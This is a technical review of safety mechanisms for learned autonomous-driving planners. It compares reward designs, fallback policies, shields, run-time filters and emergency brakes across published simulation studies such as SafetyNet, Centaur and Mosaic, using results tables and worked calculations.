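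Removing both sets of subtle rules did far less damage than removing the safety set alone. The near-certain crashes therefore come from an imbalance between the terms. The cause may be that the collision penalty is part of the safety term, so the safety weight scales it too. With only the explicit safety rule left, that weight is zero until a pedestrian is on the road in the middle third of the image. A pedestrian stepping out from the side doesn't raise the weight, so the policy may receive no penalty for a collision there. Meanwhile, the subtle efficiency rules keep rewarding speed near a crossing that looks clear. Removing them too takes away much of the incentive to drive fast there. A designer could avoid this problem by keeping the collision penalty outside the weighted terms.

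In the densest traffic, the collision rate was 6 percentage points lower for the policy trained with the full set of rules than for the one trained with the risk-factor reward. Each test had 100 drives, so this difference is suggestive but not conclusive, and in lighter traffic the two policies hardly differed. The policy's input mattered at least as much as the reward. With all six rules in the reward, a policy that received only the image features collided in 12% to 14% of drives in dense traffic, compared with 3% to 5% for one that also received a coded description of the objects and their positions.

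### A second policy with a different manoeuvre

Braking is only one way out of danger. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained a second policy to solve the same task in a different way, so that the car has an alternative if the first plan becomes too risky. Both policies lose 0.1 points per step and 5 for a collision. At the end of each episode, the second also receives

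$$R_{\text{similar}} = -\frac{\alpha}{M + \delta}$$

where $M$ measures how much its distribution of speeds differs from that of the first policy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an exact copy loses 10 points, twice the penalty for a crash. Since $M$ cannot exceed 2, even a policy with completely different speeds loses about 0.5. If $\alpha$ is too small, the second policy copies the first, and if it is too large, differing matters more than crossing safely.

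In the driving test, the car turned left across a stream of vehicles travelling at 20 m/s. The first policy learned to speed up and pass in front of them, while the second learned to slow down and pass between them. Lecerf and colleagues then enlarged the collision zone around the first oncoming vehicle by 50% to represent uncertainty about its position. The first policy's expected return dropped sharply because its path now led to a collision. The second policy's path remained safe.

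This test shows that a safe alternative existed from the start of the turn, but the test did not include switching, and a car that has already sped up may be unable to slow down in time. A follow-up paper, *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022), addresses this by starting half of the second policy's training episodes in situations the first policy had reached. A planner then simulates both policies against cautious and aggressive drivers and chooses the one less likely to crash. The paper reports much safer driving with a small loss of performance.

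### Compared with a rule-based brake

These experiments show an advantage of learning. A learned brake can give way to a lorry behind, choose a milder collision or slow down for a crossing it cannot fully see. The brake in the left-turn system does none of this. Engineers can add these behaviours to a rule, as in the calculated brake of the three-vehicle study, but each one makes the rule harder to write.

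The disadvantage is that engineers cannot read or check the trigger as they can a written rule, even when the reward is readable. Asodia and colleagues use logical rules during training, but the trained policy no longer uses them. In one recorded drive, it briefly pulled away while pedestrians were still on the crossing. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its reward as a diagram of states and penalties, but notes that the diagram does not capture the full complexity of what the policy encountered in training.

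Engineers must therefore rely on tests. Chae and colleagues' 10,000 runs without a collision at a given interval put the true collision rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for pedestrians who behave like the simulated ones. An observer also can't tell at the time whether unusual behaviour is a clever manoeuvre or a fault, as when a learned braking policy accelerates towards a braking vehicle in the tests with a lorry behind.

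The hybrid by Wang and colleagues is a partial remedy because it checks the predicted result of the learned plan without having to explain the plan. That check depends on the data each vehicle sends. If the lorry behind has weaker brakes than it reports, both harm estimates are wrong, and the hybrid may choose the worse plan.

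## Effects of a fallback layer on collisions, progress and comfort

Engineers can add a fallback to a finished policy without retraining it or changing its reward. Running the same policy with and without the fallback isolates the fallback's effect on driving. Many researchers have done this with planners, which are policies that output a path for the next few seconds instead of a single throttle or steering command. Some of these planners learned by copying recorded human driving, without a reward.

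### SafetyNet in simulation

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combines a planner trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco with a rule-based layer. The layer checks that the car can follow the planned path within acceleration and steering limits, and that the path obeys traffic rules and stays clear of the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that keep the current speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and executes the remaining one closest to the planner's path.

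The test data consisted of 80 hours of recorded driving, cut into 25-second scenes. In the simulation, other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid the car.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

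A collision here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road edge. A close call means coming within 25 cm of another road user, or having a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds or a time gap below 1 second. A scene with a collision cannot also count as a close call, so preventing a collision may add a close call to the second row. Together, collisions and close calls fell by 70%, from 166 to about 50.

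Uncomfortable braking, defined as jerk below −5 m/s³, probably became rarer because the layer rejects paths with too much jerk or acceleration, and Vitelli and colleagues usually set these limits at a comfortable level. In Aksjonov and Kyrki's left-turn system, where the fallback could only brake, an intervention made the ride worse.

Passive driving means that the car is behind the human driver's position in the recording and more than 5 m/s slower. Vitelli and colleagues regard the increase in passive driving as necessary to reduce collisions, although they hope to make the layer less conservative.

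Vitelli and colleagues also trained planners on less data. Without the fallback, planners with less than 50 hours of training data crashed far more often and sometimes didn't move at all. Adding the fallback kept collisions close to zero regardless of the amount of training data. They conclude that the fallback lets engineers safely deploy even immature planners. As in the *ShieldNN* tests, however, the collision rate with the fallback on is a poor measure of the planner's own ability.

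### Causes of fallback and the San Francisco road test

The fallback in SafetyNet intervened mainly when the planned path left the drivable surface, touched the predicted position of another road user, left too small a gap, required abrupt steering or hit a fixed obstacle. Vitelli and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found that the planner cut corners too closely and treated buses as if they were the size of cars. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights, which the researchers attribute to artificial disturbances in the training data.

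The layer missed some failures. In one scene, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about distance from the line, and its replacement path left too little room to the side.

On the road, the system drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers supervising. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars, with the fallback in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues don't report how often the safety drivers took over, and they didn't compare these results with driving without the fallback. The distance is also too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car would average 0.7 collisions in 150 miles and have none about half the time.

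### A fallback that barely moves the car

A fallback layer can reduce progress much more than SafetyNet's does. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) built a layer modelled on SafetyNet and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans for recorded scenes. When the planner's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, their layer chooses from 20 fixed paths that score well on average, instead of generating paths for the scene.

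The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7, depending on the uncertainty measure. The progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8.2 and 13.2. The overall score dropped only from 90.3 to about 65, because progress makes up five twelfths of its weighted average. A car that stands still without breaking any rule would still earn about 58 points, so a nearly complete loss of progress can be hard to see in the overall score.

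The best trigger detected 62.8% of the planner's failures and classified 73.6% of scenes correctly. A trigger that never acted would have classified 84.4% correctly, because most plans were sound. These figures imply that the best trigger flagged about 30% of scenes and that two thirds of those flags were false alarms. Even if the car had made no progress in any flagged scene, its average progress score would have stayed above 56, so either the fallback acted much more often in the main comparison or the two tests used different scenes.

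### A shield and an emergency brake in a car park

A fallback layer can also act before an emergency brake does. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, tested this in a simulated car park. The policy had learned to follow a planned route, and the safety mechanism was responsible for avoiding pedestrians. One mechanism was an emergency brake triggered by time-to-collision. The other was a shield that estimates the probability of avoiding a pedestrian over the next few steps. It accepts an action $a$ if

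$$P(\text{avoid}\mid a) \ge \lambda \, P(\text{avoid}\mid \text{safest action})$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, for example, if the safest action has a 99% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield allows any action with at least a 94% chance. It replaces any other action with a safer throttle or brake setting, which need not be full braking.

Cano Córdoba ran 20 arrangements of pedestrians for 20 seconds each. When both mechanisms were triggered at once, the emergency brake had priority. The table gives averages.

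| Measure | Brake only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | – | 8% |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |

The shield alone gave the smoothest ride, with similar distances to pedestrians. Adding the shield to the brake more than halved the time under emergency braking, but the car used the brake pedal more and stayed further from its goal. Cano Córdoba suggests that the combination may be too conservative.

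The evidence for this is limited. The distance to the goal had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 metres, so a difference of 1 metre could be due to chance. The thesis doesn't report collision counts or how often the shield intervened. The drop from 19% to 8% therefore covers only one of the two mechanisms, and the total time with either one active could have risen.

### A run-time filter on an unchanged merging policy

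*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a filter to a DQN policy for motorway merging and three other simulated driving tasks.

The filter starts each drive with a risk budget, which the car uses up by coming close to other vehicles. The risk limit for each step is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.04 if the car has used 8 points after 50 steps. The filter lowers the limit further in dense or changing traffic. When the predicted risk of the policy's action exceeds the limit, the filter replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk.

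The collision rate in merging fell from 11.2% to 1.2%, and the average over all four tasks fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. These averages combine four traffic conditions, and the filter did not help equally in all of them:

| Merging traffic | Policy alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant conditions | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Mild changes | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Average changes | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| Large changes | 2.5% | 2.0% |

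The filter made little difference in the most variable traffic. The unfiltered policy crashed far less there than in constant conditions, and Tomashevskiy doesn't explain why.

The tables of detailed results also probably contain a processing error. For the filtered policy in the most variable merging traffic, the collision rate is 0.0198, the proximity risk is 0.0198 and the minimum distance is 19.80, all with a standard deviation of 0.007. Similar matches occur throughout the tables, and measures in different units are unlikely to agree this closely. The reductions are provisional until someone reruns the experiments, for which Tomashevskiy provides code.

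The study contains no measured speed, reward, merging time or intervention rate. Its only evidence on efficiency is a theoretical limit on the change in return:

$$\left|V_{\text{filtered}} - V_{\text{policy}}\right| \le \frac{\eta\,\Delta_r}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\eta$ is the highest probability of an intervention at any step, and $\Delta_r$ is the most that an intervention can change the reward at that step. With $\eta = 5\%$, $\Delta_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 5 points. However, the proof includes changes in reward only at steps where the filter intervenes. If the filter makes a car brake and miss a gap, the car may wait at the end of the slip road for many steps without another intervention. The limit leaves out the reward lost during that wait, so it doesn't establish that the filter preserves progress.

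### Emergency brakes on public benchmarks

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent ablation, on nuPlan. It combines a learned planner, FlowDrive*, with a rule-based one, PDM-Closed. At each step, it checks both plans for an at-fault collision within two seconds. It executes the higher-scoring plan among those that pass, and brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² if neither does.

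Both planners already had a simpler emergency brake, which acted only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². Le Large and colleagues replaced it with the shared check, which works at every speed. The table shows results for 1,118 scenes in which other vehicles react to the car.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Steps with emergency braking | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original brake | 25 | 0.16% | 92.18 |
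| FlowDrive*, original brake | 25 | 0.29% | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no check or brake | 40 | none | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 17 | 0.14% | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive*, shared check | 15 | 0.31% | 93.37 |
| Both planners, shared check | 16 | 0.12% | 94.18 |

Removing the check from the combined system raised collisions from 16 to 40. Replacing the original brake with the shared one also reduced collisions, but this introduced both a wider speed range and harder braking, so the results don't separate their effects.

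Adding the second planner reduced emergency braking from 0.31% of steps with FlowDrive* alone to 0.12%, because one planner often had an acceptable plan when the other did not. Collisions did not fall further. The overall score includes progress and comfort, but Le Large and colleagues don't list these separately for the ablation.

They attributed ten of the 16 remaining collisions to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that start with a crash already unavoidable, and two to the other vehicle. The last four resulted from noise in the detected positions or from the limits of the check, which assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction. If the first 12 collisions also occurred without the check, the check reduced the other collisions from 28 to 4.

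A rule-based planner can avoid collisions and still get stuck. *SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between a rule-based and a learned planner. In its ablation, the rule-based planner alone scored 88% lower than the full system in overtaking scenes and 100% lower at accident sites. The learned planner alone scored 6% lower than the full system in scenes with jaywalkers.

Scores also depend on how simulated traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's reactive vehicles with more realistic ones, and both rule-based planners and a hybrid with rule-based processing scored lower on it. Scores on the original benchmark may therefore be too high for systems that rely on rules.

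*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves a learned planner unchanged and adds software that refines its path, checks for collisions and brakes when necessary. If no path passes the collision check, the car follows the centre of its route. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, collisions fell by 17%, from 117 to 97, while average route completion rose from 55.7% to 71.5%. Because the car also drove further, collisions per kilometre fell by about 35% if the routes are of similar length. The comparison tests all the additions together, so the braking may account for only part of the gain.

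Hu and colleagues also tested a more cautious check but did not adopt it. Their system considers only the most likely movement of every other road user. Requiring clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10% raised the share of situations without an acceptable path from 11.2% to 22.6%.

### Equal collision rates with different intervention rates

Suppose two systems each have 0.3 collisions per 1,000 km. System A needs its fallback 20 times in that distance and system B twice. The fallback fails in 1% of activations, every failure ends in a crash, and there are no false alarms. The remaining collisions are of a kind the fallback doesn't check for, such as sideswipes.

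| Per 1,000 km | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 2 |
| Collisions after the fallback fails | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Collisions the fallback doesn't check for | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| All collisions | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All collisions if the fallback fails in 2% of activations | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| All collisions with the fallback disconnected | 20.1 | 2.28 |

Systems A and B have equal collision totals but different problems. A has a weak policy and depends on its brake, so if a wet road or a dirty sensor doubles the brake's failure rate, A's collisions rise by two thirds. The same change raises B's by 7%. Improving the fallback would help A, while B needs protection against other kinds of collision.

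The intervention rate is also easier to measure than the collision rate. If one system has 20 interventions in a 1,000 km test and another has two, the difference is clear, but most tests of that length would have no collisions with either system.

Figures for fallback use can be hard to compare across systems because they may count different things. SafetyNet's fallback was in control for 7.9% of the driving time, including gentle corrections. Mosaic's was in control for 0.12% of time steps, but that figure covers only emergency stops after both planners had failed. The difference therefore doesn't show that SafetyNet had a much worse planner. A useful report gives the number of interventions per kilometre and the time under each type of response.

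An evaluation of a fallback layer should separate necessary interventions from false alarms, which researchers can do in simulation by replaying a scene without the intervention. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a nuPlan scene in which three brief interventions kept the car from hitting a vehicle that entered its path. The car crashed in replays without either the first or the second intervention. Without the third, it only passed closer to the other vehicle.

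Progress and comfort need to be measured separately from collisions. In their cruise-control tests, Zhou and colleagues list collisions, tracking error, jerk, and the size and frequency of corrections. They treat the safety of the emergency braking separately. They also found that the filter itself took about 1.6 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, though the hardware in a car may be slower.

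Benchmarks such as nuPlan can easily miss rear-end risk because they count at-fault collisions, and a driver who hits a braking car from behind is usually at fault. Suppose a car travels at 14 m/s and another vehicle follows 15 metres behind at the same speed, with a driver who takes one second to react. If the car makes an emergency stop at 4.05 m/s², the driver behind must brake at about 3.9 m/s² to avoid a crash. If it stops at 8 m/s², as Mosaic's fallback does, the driver behind must brake at about 7.4 m/s², which may be impossible on a wet road. A test can capture this risk by recording the gap behind the car at each intervention and how hard the following vehicle must brake.
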